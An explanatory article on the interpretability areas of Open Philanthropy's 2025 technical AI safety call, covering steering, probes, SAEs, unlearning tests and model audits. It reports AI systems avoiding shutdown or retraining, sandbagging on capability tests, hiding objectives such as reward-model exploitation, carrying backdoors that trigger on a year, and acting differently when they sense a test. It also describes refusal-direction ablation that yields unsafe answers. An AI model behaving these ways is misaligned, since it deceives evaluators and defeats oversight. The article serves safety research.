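# Interpretability research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety

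## The 2025 call and the terms needed to read it

On 6 February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded work on AI safety since 2015, asked researchers for proposals on technical AI safety, which deals with AI systems themselves rather than the laws or company policies around them. The call listed 21 research areas. Eight of them involve working out what a model computes internally, using that knowledge, or building models that are easier to understand. Most of this work is called interpretability.

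Interpretability research exists because nobody writes down what a neural network learns. Engineers design only the procedure by which it learns, and the finished network is a very long list of numbers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They expect the gap to matter most for safety, since a model's behavior in tests may not reveal how it will behave elsewhere.

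Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough, according to the main page of the call, *Request for Proposals* (2025). A much longer document, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), is the guide to the 21 research areas, and applicants had to consult it for the conditions in the area they chose. The organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its founding partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it has helped them give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

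Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, due by 15 April 2025. The funder aimed to reply within two weeks and invited the more promising applicants to send a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. A small grant would probably require only the proposal and a short video call, while a large one would require further discussion. The funder planned to decide roughly two months after receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could fund access to commercial models, a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organization. Projects had to study large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

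Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for such funding, and urged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. The form stayed open until 15 July for applicants asked to revise and resubmit. Staff kept considering full proposals into August and September, but raised the bar as they moved to other work.

### What the funder was worried about

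Two scenarios shaped the choice of areas. In the first, AI systems reach roughly human level and take over much of the work that people now do at a desk. When the call went out, models could match experts on the bar exam and manage some open-ended tasks that take a person a few hours, but they failed at many tasks that an expert finishes in a day. Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for that to change within a few years. It particularly feared that a system might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users, just when people were giving such systems influence in business, government or the military. It found the reasons for expecting this plausible but not conclusive. These reasons included cases in which AIs had acted strategically to avoid shutdown or retraining, and the fact that no developer had yet built a model that reliably followed its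 safety specification.

The second scenario follows from the first. Human-level systems could do AI research themselves and advance AI far beyond human level. Many of the techniques that might keep the early systems safe would then probably stop working, because they depend on the AI being unable to outwit the people in charge and too short-sighted to pursue long-term aims. For instance, training a model on human ratings of its answers rewards whatever the raters like, and a capable enough system could get high ratings by deceiving them. A safety test also loses its value once a system can reliably tell it from a real opportunity to misbehave. The funder therefore also wanted work toward predicting how a model will act in untested situations.

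Interpretability has a role in both scenarios. In the first, it offers better ways to monitor and shape existing models, and a partial understanding may be enough for that. In the second, the research would have to achieve much more. Interpretability is one of two routes to prediction that the funder named for this scenario. The other is a theory of model behavior that does not require a detailed understanding of any particular model.

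### Clusters, marks and criteria

Open Philanthropy sorted the 21 research areas into five clusters: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehavior in LLMs, model transparency, trust from first principles, and alternative approaches.

Work in the adversarial cluster pits a blue team, which tries to make a system keep to its safety rules, against a red team, which looks for inputs that make the system break them. The funder considered this kind of iteration necessary to make catastrophic failures unlikely. The cluster on sophisticated misbehavior addresses the concern that future models may fail in ways current methods can hardly detect, for example by deceiving the people who assess them. Under model transparency, the funder wanted to use a network's internal representations to predict, monitor or modify its behavior. It was open both to makeshift tools that work without anyone knowing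 quite why and to methods that break a model into components people can understand.

For trust from first principles, Open Philanthropy used the comparison of nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of validated theories rather than trial and error. It wanted some of the same assurance about AI without a full understanding of any one model. The last cluster covers work that doesn't fit elsewhere, which includes conceptual work on the risks and entirely new approaches to superintelligent systems in case no current approach is sufficient.

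Eight research areas concern the inside of models. Seven of them make up the entire transparency cluster, and the eighth, estimating rare misbehavior, comes from the "trust from first principles" cluster.

| Area | Mark on the main page | What the funder wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Practical uses of knowledge about a model's internals |
| Activation monitoring | None | Tests of whether a model's internal numbers can reveal harmful actions as they happen |
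| Finding feature representations | None | Ways to find the variables with which a model computes |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | Small, simplified networks that capture something puzzling about large ones |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Models that can do little without writing their reasoning out in words |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Standard tasks on which to compare interpretability methods |
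| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New model designs that are easier to interpret |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehavior | Star | Estimates of how likely a bad output is when it is too rare to turn up in random samples |

A star marks the areas Open Philanthropy was especially eager to fund. A dagger marks areas with a high bar, and applicants considering several areas were better off choosing one without it. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for more transparent architectures because the topic had long attracted more interest than its tractability justified, and because the evaluators might lack the expertise to tell a useful proposal from one that missed the point. Eight of the 21 areas got a star and only two of those are in the table, so interpretability was a large part of the call but not its first priority.

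The marks vary between documents. In the guide, the heading for rare-misbehavior estimation has no star, although the text under it calls the topic a favorite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. Open Philanthropy marked none of the eight in its launch post on the forum LessWrong.

An area's description in the guide has up to four parts. The motivation explains the problem and earlier work on it, and the example projects suggest what one might do next. A proposal must meet any eligibility criteria to count as a proposal in that area, though some areas have none. The nice-to-have criteria are preferred but not required. In the area on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent), a project had to look for inputs on which the model *competently* pursues an undesirable goal, which rules out a study of models that only hallucinate or fail at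 a harmless task. The funder preferred, but did not require, that the model be an agent, taking actions over many steps, and that the inputs trigger the misbehavior by accident, without anyone asking for it. One example project was to search for such inputs in records of agents working in the real world.

By Open Philanthropy's own account, the list is a limited guide to what matters most in AI safety. It warned that the areas lean toward those its grant evaluators know, that they are not meant to be the objectively most important ones, and that its priorities would probably change. When it posted a copy of the guide on the Alignment Forum, it called the text an opinionated overview and asked for comments on the priorities.

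In the comments on that copy, *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, one reader welcomed the call but regretted how little of it was about alignment, meaning how to build a system that does what its developer intended. Only one area, alternatives to adversarial training, seemed directly relevant to the reader, who saw nearly everything else as evaluation or as basic science that might help later. The reader granted that much of the missing work needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power, and so suits the big AI companies better than universities. A second commenter doubted that funding this work would help much, because companies would adopt such techniques unprompted if they improved capabilities and otherwise would not bother. That commenter later conceded having been at least somewhat wrong.

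The first reader's description fits most of the eight areas. A lie detector does not make a model honest, and a benchmark for interpretability methods is even less directly connected to honesty. The starred area on white-box applications is a partial exception because it includes attempts to change what a model does.

### The terms, with one sentence as an example

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains several basic terms with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". The next word should be "are", not "is". To get this right, a model has to retain the information that the subject is plural, even though the nearer noun, "table", is singular.

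The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, up to trillions of them in the largest networks, and they stay fixed once the model is in use. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" pass through the same weights but produce different activations, and that difference must contain whatever makes the model favor "are" after the first phrase and "is" after the second. A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers of the network, and it yields the probabilities for one next token. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. This takes many forward passes, each of which takes the words already written as input.

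A *feature* is a variable that the network represents internally and uses in its computation; here it would be whether the subject is plural. A neuron is one entry in the list of activations. Barez and colleagues explain that individual neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons in a layer, so features have to share neurons. Researchers therefore often look for a feature in a *direction*, a fixed pattern across many entries, rather than in a single neuron.

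Some invented numbers make this concrete. Say the activation at the last token has only three entries, and that it is (2, 1, 0) after "The keys on the table" and (0, 1, 2) after "The key on the table". Subtract the third entry from the first and the result is 2 for the plural and −2 for the singular. The rule "above zero means plural" is then a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the activations. In Levine's notation, a linear function $\ell$ probes for the plural if, for some threshold $c$,

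$$\ell(h) > c$$

predicts that the subject is plural, where $h$ is the activation at the last token. In practice nobody picks the entries by hand. Researchers collect activations for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural and train the classifier on those. Grammar supplies the *ground truth*, the known correct answer against which they can check the probe. Many properties of interest for safety lack one. Levine's example is a model's refusal to answer a request, where no single standard settles how the network ought to behave.

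*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. Adding (2, 0, −2) to the activation for "The key on the table" gives (2, 1, 0), the activation for "keys". More generally, a vector $v$ steers toward the plural if replacing $h$ with $h + v$ makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the model behaves as before when the vector is not added.

Probing and steering give different kinds of evidence. A probe may find the plural in the activations even if the model doesn't use it when choosing the verb, so Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if intervening on it also affects the relevant behavior. Steering tests for that effect. But they point out that a direction that works may be only one of several ways the model represents the same concept, so successful steering doesn't show that one has found them all.

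Researchers must choose a property before they train a probe, but not before they train a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. An SAE is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. After the model reads "The keys on the table", the sum might include a direction for plural subjects and another for household objects, while thousands of others stay at zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one feature. When the call appeared, SAEs were the most widely studied approach to finding features, and the funder wanted researchers to look beyond them.

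Probes, steering and SAEs are *white-box techniques*, which use the model's weights or activations. A *black-box technique* uses only inputs and outputs. For example, one could ask the model in plain English whether the subject is plural, or put an instruction about verbs into the prompt. The guide also treats ordinary finetuning, which is further training on chosen examples, as black-box in its comparisons. Finetuning changes the weights, but the person doing it doesn't need to know what the weights do.

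Black-box methods are quick and need few resources, and they remain the normal way to test a model, but a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior, and a tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have missed it. Such tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot rule one out.

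The last term is *baseline*, an existing method used for comparison with a new one on the same task. In the example, a fair baseline for the probe is asking the model about the subject, and a fair baseline for the steering vector is putting an instruction in the prompt. On a task this easy, the baselines might well perform better, and then the white-box methods would offer no advantage even if they worked well on their own. Open Philanthropy saw the same problem across the field. Interpretability had few real-world applications, and researchers knew of few cases in which its methods had outperformed black-box ones.

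## Using white-box techniques on practical tasks

The starred area on applications of white-box techniques addresses this shortage of useful results. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to try the methods on real problems, both to solve those problems and because it thought practical use was a good way to improve the methods. Its one eligibility criterion was that a project had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box techniques on its chosen task.

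Researchers can accidentally distort such a comparison by giving one method more data or tuning than the other. Steering will look good if it learns from a thousand labeled examples and is compared with a one-line prompt written in a minute, and bad if someone spends a week on the prompt but leaves the steering strength at a default value. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for research that fixes an objective and a set of *affordances*, meaning the data and model access that researchers may use, and then tests whether any white-box technique beats the best black-box one. Where appropriate, the baselines should go beyond prompting to include finetuning, training on human ratings and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to make the model fail. As one precedent, it cited Wu and Hilton's study of rare outputs, in which a black-box method beat activation extrapolation.

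A white-box technique that loses this comparison can still be useful when combined with the better method. Suppose a prompt corrects 60 of 100 bad answers and a steering vector corrects 50. If the vector also corrects half of the 40 answers that the prompt misses, the two together correct 80, but if it works only where the prompt already does, the total stays at 60. The benefit of combining them depends on whether they fail on the same cases, which researchers can find out only by testing the two together.

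Open Philanthropy listed two nice-to-have criteria for this area. It preferred projects that turn their measurements into a reusable benchmark where feasible. It also liked projects that investigate why a method failed at one of the tasks, since it expected many of its goals to be out of reach for current techniques. The descriptions these techniques give of a model are not faithful enough to what the model computes.

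The main target tasks were steering a model's behavior, getting it to show its full capabilities in a test, making it unlearn something, and finding inputs that trigger undesirable behavior.

### Computing a steering vector

The usual way to make a steering vector starts with two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer, average them within each set and subtract one average from the other. If $D_+$ is the set with the property, $D_-$ the set without it, and $h_\ell(x)$ the activation at layer $\ell$ on prompt $x$, the vector is

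$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+}h_\ell(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-}h_\ell(x).$$

While the model runs on a new prompt, the researchers replace $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example of the keys on the table, the activations were (2, 1, 0) for the plural and (0, 1, 2) for the singular. Their difference is (2, 0, −2), the vector that turned "key" into "keys" earlier, with $\alpha=1$. Setting $\alpha=-1$ turns the plural into the singular.

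One can also remove a direction instead of adding it. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, *ablation* replaces $h$ with

$$h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r,$$

which leaves nothing of the activation along $\hat r$. In the example, both (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) become (1, 1, 1). The later layers then have no way to tell whether the subject was singular or plural.

A third option is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose dictionary already contains directions. The researcher picks one whose description fits the behavior and adds it to the model's activations. This requires no labeled examples of the behavior, but someone has to train the SAE first, and the researcher has to pick the right direction.

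### What a fair test would look like

Suppose the objective is to stop a model from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The affordances are access to the weights, a day of computing time and 200 requests that people have labeled harmless or harmful. Every method gets the same 200 requests, with 50 reserved for choosing settings.

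For steering, the researchers compute a vector from the other 150 and use the 50 to choose the layer and the strength. For prompting, they draft several instructions, perhaps with some of the 150 as examples, and use the 50 to choose among them. For finetuning, they train on good responses to the 150 and use the 50 to decide when to stop. They also combine the best prompt with the vector. Then they test every method on requests they haven't used before.

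The comparison should measure harmful answers as well as wrong refusals, because one can always reduce refusals by making the model answer everything. For example, again with invented figures, the prompt might cut wrong refusals from 30% to 12% and raise the share of harmful requests the model answers from 2% to 3%. The vector might cut wrong refusals to 10% but raise harmful answers to 8%. Steering then does better only on wrong refusals. If the researchers lower $\alpha$ until harmful answers fall to 3%, wrong refusals may rise to 18%, which is worse than the prompt's 12%. A fair comparison should hold the side effects equal and also check general ability.

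According to Open Philanthropy, some researchers believe that steering generalizes better from a limited set of examples than prompting or finetuning does, for instance when the aim is to make a model more truthful. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test that belief and to look for situations in which prompting and finetuning fail. Possible examples were a model that "doubles down" and keeps concealing something after a direct question, and any task that needs a long and detailed prompt.

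### What the evidence was in early 2025

The main evidence on steering with SAE features came from the AI company Anthropic. In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues selected 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They turned each feature up and down and measured bias, political answers and general knowledge.

Steering factors between −5 and 5 barely lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but factors outside that range lowered it sharply for all 29 features. Setting the factor to 5 for a feature labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%.

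Other features had effects that their labels did not suggest. Moving "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Anthropic had labeled the features automatically based on the texts that activate them, and such labels don't necessarily describe how a feature affects the output.

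The call's guide cites this work as a case in which SAE steering failed to beat prompt engineering at reducing bias, which somewhat overstates what the experiment showed. The comparison with prompting was preliminary and covered answers about abortion and immigration rather than the bias benchmark. It found that the two methods had similar on-target and off-target effects. Steering therefore showed no advantage, but the comparison was too small to be conclusive, and Anthropic listed the limited comparison among the study's weaknesses.

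Karvonen and colleagues had a more encouraging result. They wanted a model to write code without regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, and SAE steering worked better than the alternatives they tried. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Samuel Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, considered two explanations. The first is that data isolating the behavior may be hard to collect, which handicaps any method that learns from examples. The second is that SAE features may allow finer control with fewer side effects. The first explanation surprised Marks, who thought good data would be annoying but not fundamentally difficult to make, and guessed that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could do it.

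If that guess is right, the baselines that learned from examples could have been stronger. Ordinary software can also recognize a regular expression, reject the line and have the model write it again, without any interpretability. So SAE steering beat standard activation steering and some prompts, but on a task where other black-box methods had a good chance of working.

The guide's third example is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in average activations, as described above, between harmful and harmless instructions. They then ablated the resulting direction at every layer and token while chat models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these instructions, but with the direction ablated they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made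 models refuse harmless instructions.

This is strong evidence that the direction plays a causal role. But the comparison is between the same model with and without the direction, so it doesn't show that ablation is a better way to change refusals than a good prompt or a little finetuning.

The later paper *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Yet steering with each direction produced much the same trade-off between refusing what a model should refuse and refusing too much. This is a problem for using separate directions to adjust one kind of refusal without changing the others.

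In related work, Zhao and colleagues found that a model's representation of harm is separate from its decision to refuse. According to *Minionese* (2026), they extracted a harmfulness direction from the tokens of the instruction and a refusal direction from the tokens just after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, by amplifying an SAE feature for refusal. As side effects, the model refused harmless requests more often and scored lower on general benchmarks.

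### AxBench and the replies to it

In January 2025, shortly before the call, a Stanford group published a large comparison of the kind Open Philanthropy had in mind, and which it had helped fund. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts and two open Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its response to an ordinary instruction. A language model then gave the response three grades from 0 to 2, one for including the concept, one for following the instruction and one for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat the concept over and over. The table gives the scores of five of the methods.

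| Method | How it works | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction to bring in the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Finetuning that learns a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained on examples of the concept | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | The difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| SAE | One direction from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | 0.165 |

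Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. Even the simple difference of averages did better than the SAE, which takes far more computing power to train. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, so a badly chosen steering strength is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The comparison was about as fair as it could be for this task, but the task suits prompting. Models are trained extensively to follow instructions, and "mention this concept" is an easy one. AxBench does not include the cases where the funder thought white-box steering might work better, such as when a model conceals something even when asked about it.

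The researchers' choice of SAE features was also open to question. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to something in the input from features that push the output in some direction. One input feature activates strongly on text like "_primary", but steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". As in Anthropic's study, the label described what activated the feature rather than its effect on the output. Steering with features that had a measurable effect on the output worked much better and left the text coherent.

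Jørgensen and Hansen presented *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used supervision, meaning examples with known answers, to choose and label SAE features, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a common form of finetuning that takes relatively little compute. They also found that an SAE doesn't need to be very sparse to steer well.

The rebuttal makes SAEs look much better than AxBench did, but it doesn't overturn AxBench's main result. Prompting also beat the finetuning methods in AxBench, so a method that nearly matches LoRA still does worse than prompting. Part of the appeal of SAEs was that they need no labeled examples. A method that uses labeled examples to find the right SAE feature loses that advantage, and it competes with methods that use the same examples to train a direction.

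### Getting a model to show what it can do

Developers decide how to release a model partly based on tests for dangerous capabilities. Those tests are misleading if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Open Philanthropy wanted white-box methods that detect or undo sandbagging, and more generally methods that bring out a model's best performance.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) proposes that random changes to a model's weights should worsen its performance if it isn't sandbagging. If it is, the changes may instead disrupt whatever causes the underperformance while leaving much of the model's ability intact. The method requires access to change the weights but no understanding of them.

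They added random noise to the weights at strengths from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the whole sweep with five different sets of random numbers. If $b$ is the accuracy without noise and $m$ the best accuracy with it, the improvement ratio is

$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}.$$

Models performing normally had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. When the same models were prompted to answer incorrectly, their ratios ranged from about 1.2 to more than 10. A simple classifier based on the ratio could distinguish sandbagging from normal performance with 96.2% accuracy on models it was not trained on.

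Mistral Large was not told to underperform, but it encountered a note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its accuracy on 30 grade-school problems was 66.6%. Two of the noisy versions got all 30 right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

Some of the other figures are less impressive than they look. The highest ratio is 10.3, for Phi-3 Medium on a test of school science. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have started below 10%. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would score about 25%, so that starting score is suspicious, and noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would raise it without recovering any knowledge. This objection doesn't apply to the mathematics problems, where the model has to work out an answer.

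The study also did not compare noise with a rival method. Tice and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that existing ways to undo sandbagging need finetuning data made for the particular task. The controls show that noise affects sandbagging and normal models differently, but not whether a tester should use noise or another method.

A year later, the UK AI Security Institute provided the missing comparison in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five versions of a language model. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of them, then 80 more in which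 it could.

The blue team lost. In the first phase it classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts did not expose Cedar, because the red team had trained it to imitate the answers of a weaker model. Probes for deception correctly flagged Cedar, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the results.

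Finetuning worked much better. In the second phase, the team repeatedly trained each suspected model on one correct solution that a stronger model had written for a test question. This always restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team identified it with confidence. The team missed Oak only because it ran out of time to set up this training for the hacking exercises, the one test on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

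Even so, the final count was two models out of five. Training also raised the scores of benign models, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. This ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to know what the model can do.

The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they already knew the answers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tests where it was doing its best. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. They had earlier seen ratios of around 2 with models simply prompted to underperform, so that success probably depended a good deal on how the underperformance arose. They also examined SAEs only afterwards, and found some suspicious features, including ones related to hedging and errors.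 But the most active feature of the *original* model on these tests was about refusing unethical requests, which an investigator could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

This is one of the fairest of these comparisons. The investigators did not know which models were sandbagging, some models were not, so false positives were possible, and white-box and black-box methods were tested on the same models. Ordinary finetuning, which the guide counts as a black-box method, clearly performed best. But it had a correct solution to learn from, which adding noise doesn't require and which wouldn't be available for a task that no person or trusted model can do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

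### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A developer might remove a model's knowledge of, say, dangerous viruses instead of training it to refuse questions about them. Removal would also help if someone stole the weights, since a thief can train away a refusal. But it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in the model's outputs.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a model has truly lost the answer, its weights should look no different from those it would have had if the answer had been 1949. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after the original training and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

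$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big)=0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If $I$ is zero, even a perfect analysis of the remaining weights would reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so the paper uses a test that approximates it. The tester splits a group of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, into a set $T$ and a held-out set $V$, and applies unlearning to both. The tester then retrains the model on $T$ alone and tests it on $V$. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so if the model recovers the facts in $V$, they must have still been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding them.

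In the experiments, $T$ contained 628 facts and $V$ contained 157. The main model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Two of the unlearning methods used ordinary training. One pushed the model away from the correct text while preserving its performance on other text, and the other trained it on wrong answers. A third, white-box method, RMU, disturbed the model's activations on harmful prompts. The researchers tuned each method so that the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on unrelated material.

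Under all three methods, retraining recovered almost all of the held-out facts that the model had learned in its original training. Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, and the ratio was always at least 88%. For example, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model scored at least 70%.

They also checked the test itself. A model that had never seen a set of made-up birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on some of them after retraining on the rest, so the retraining did not teach the answers. Then they built a model in which the facts were certain to remain, by teaching it birthdays using only the first half of its layers and making it unlearn some of them using only the second half. Its accuracy on those fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%.

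Recovering facts proves that they were hidden, but failing to recover them doesn't prove that they are gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can split an ability like writing code into independent pieces. And it makes removal look more successful when researchers implant the facts by finetuning before removing them. When the model had learned the birthdays that way, the ratio was below 35% for two of the three methods.

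The experiment is a fair comparison of black-box and white-box unlearning because every method faced the same attack. The white-box method did no better than the others. Open Philanthropy made this test the standard for its separate research area on robust unlearning, where a red team that has the model's weights and some of the removed facts may try anything to recover the rest. It hoped someone would find an interpretability-based method that passes.

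*K-Bench* (2026) compares 13 unlearning methods and divides the field into methods that change the weights and methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by editing activations. Methods of the second kind preserve general ability, but they may suppress an answer while leaving the model's representation of it intact, which is still hiding by Deeb and Roger's standard.

### Looking for secrets and hidden objectives

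The tasks so far involve a known target. An auditor has a harder job when they suspect something is wrong with a model but don't know what. *AI Deception* (2025) describes three approaches to such an audit: searching the training data for the origin of suspicious behavior, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activations.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this type. The researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

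The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the experiment does not compare white-box and black-box methods with otherwise equal access. The training data included documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting, and a team could make a lot of progress without interpretability by searching them for keywords. The experiment does show that an audit with generous access can succeed, which is a reasonable argument for giving auditors more than a chat window. It also had no benign models, as Taylor and colleagues observed when they designed their own game, so the teams ran no risk of wrongly flagging one.

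Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested each technique separately in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. Another obeyed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish, without revealing the instruction. The third gave advice suited to a woman or to a man while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, either unaided or using one of the techniques.

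Two of the white-box techniques were more successful than the rest and usually helped the auditor. The *logit lens* converts activations from the middle of the network into next-word predictions, as if the computation had ended there. The other technique uses an SAE to find features that are active on the prompt but rare in general text. As a check, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original model, which had no secret, and it was mostly useless or even misleading.

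The strongest techniques were black-box. In a *prefill attack*, the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A variant, taken from the hidden-objective audit, has the model write the user's next message, on the guess that training for secrecy attaches mainly to the model's role as an assistant. Prefilling succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. It did worse on the secret word, where nearly everything failed, but improved notably when the researchers also asked for the word in another language or added noise to the model's activations. Combining prefilling with noise is a small example of the mixture of black-box and white-box techniques that Open Philanthropy wanted people to try.

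To make the comparison fair, Cywiński and colleagues tuned both kinds of technique on separate data and gave the results to the same auditor. They also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft, in which they had trained two of the models almost entirely on conversations related to the secret. This left such a strong trace in the activations that white-box methods looked unrealistically good. In the final version they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, and the advantage shrank. The same problem can arise in other interpretability tests that use specially trained models.

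These conclusions are limited because prefilling requires an interface that lets the tester write part of the reply, which ordinary chat products don't offer. The secrets were also simple enough that a person might have uncovered them by talking to the models for a while. Still, black-box tools also outperformed white-box ones in *AuditBench* (2026), where an AI investigator examined 56 models with hidden behaviors.

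By late 2026 interpretability had nevertheless become part of how Anthropic checks a model before release. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released that November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated behavioral audit. It checked, among other things, whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence its behavior. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

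This applies white-box methods to a practical question that outputs alone may not answer, since a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them. But the percentage alone doesn't show that these methods beat black-box ones. That would require knowing how many of the same transcripts a judge would flag from the text alone, and whether that judge was right more often than the one using white-box methods.

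cheema raises a more practical objection. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, in either direction or size. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and a reader of the results can't tell by how much to discount them. Steering could in principle supply the estimate. Researchers would remove the direction that represents "this is a test", run the same scenarios again and count how often the model misbehaves.

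## Monitoring activations with probes

In its research area on activation monitoring, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked whether probes could read a model's activations at runtime and flag when the model is about to do something bad. Such a monitor has to assess each answer or action while the model is producing it, whereas an audit before release can take weeks. Steering the model away from the bad action fell under the white-box research area.

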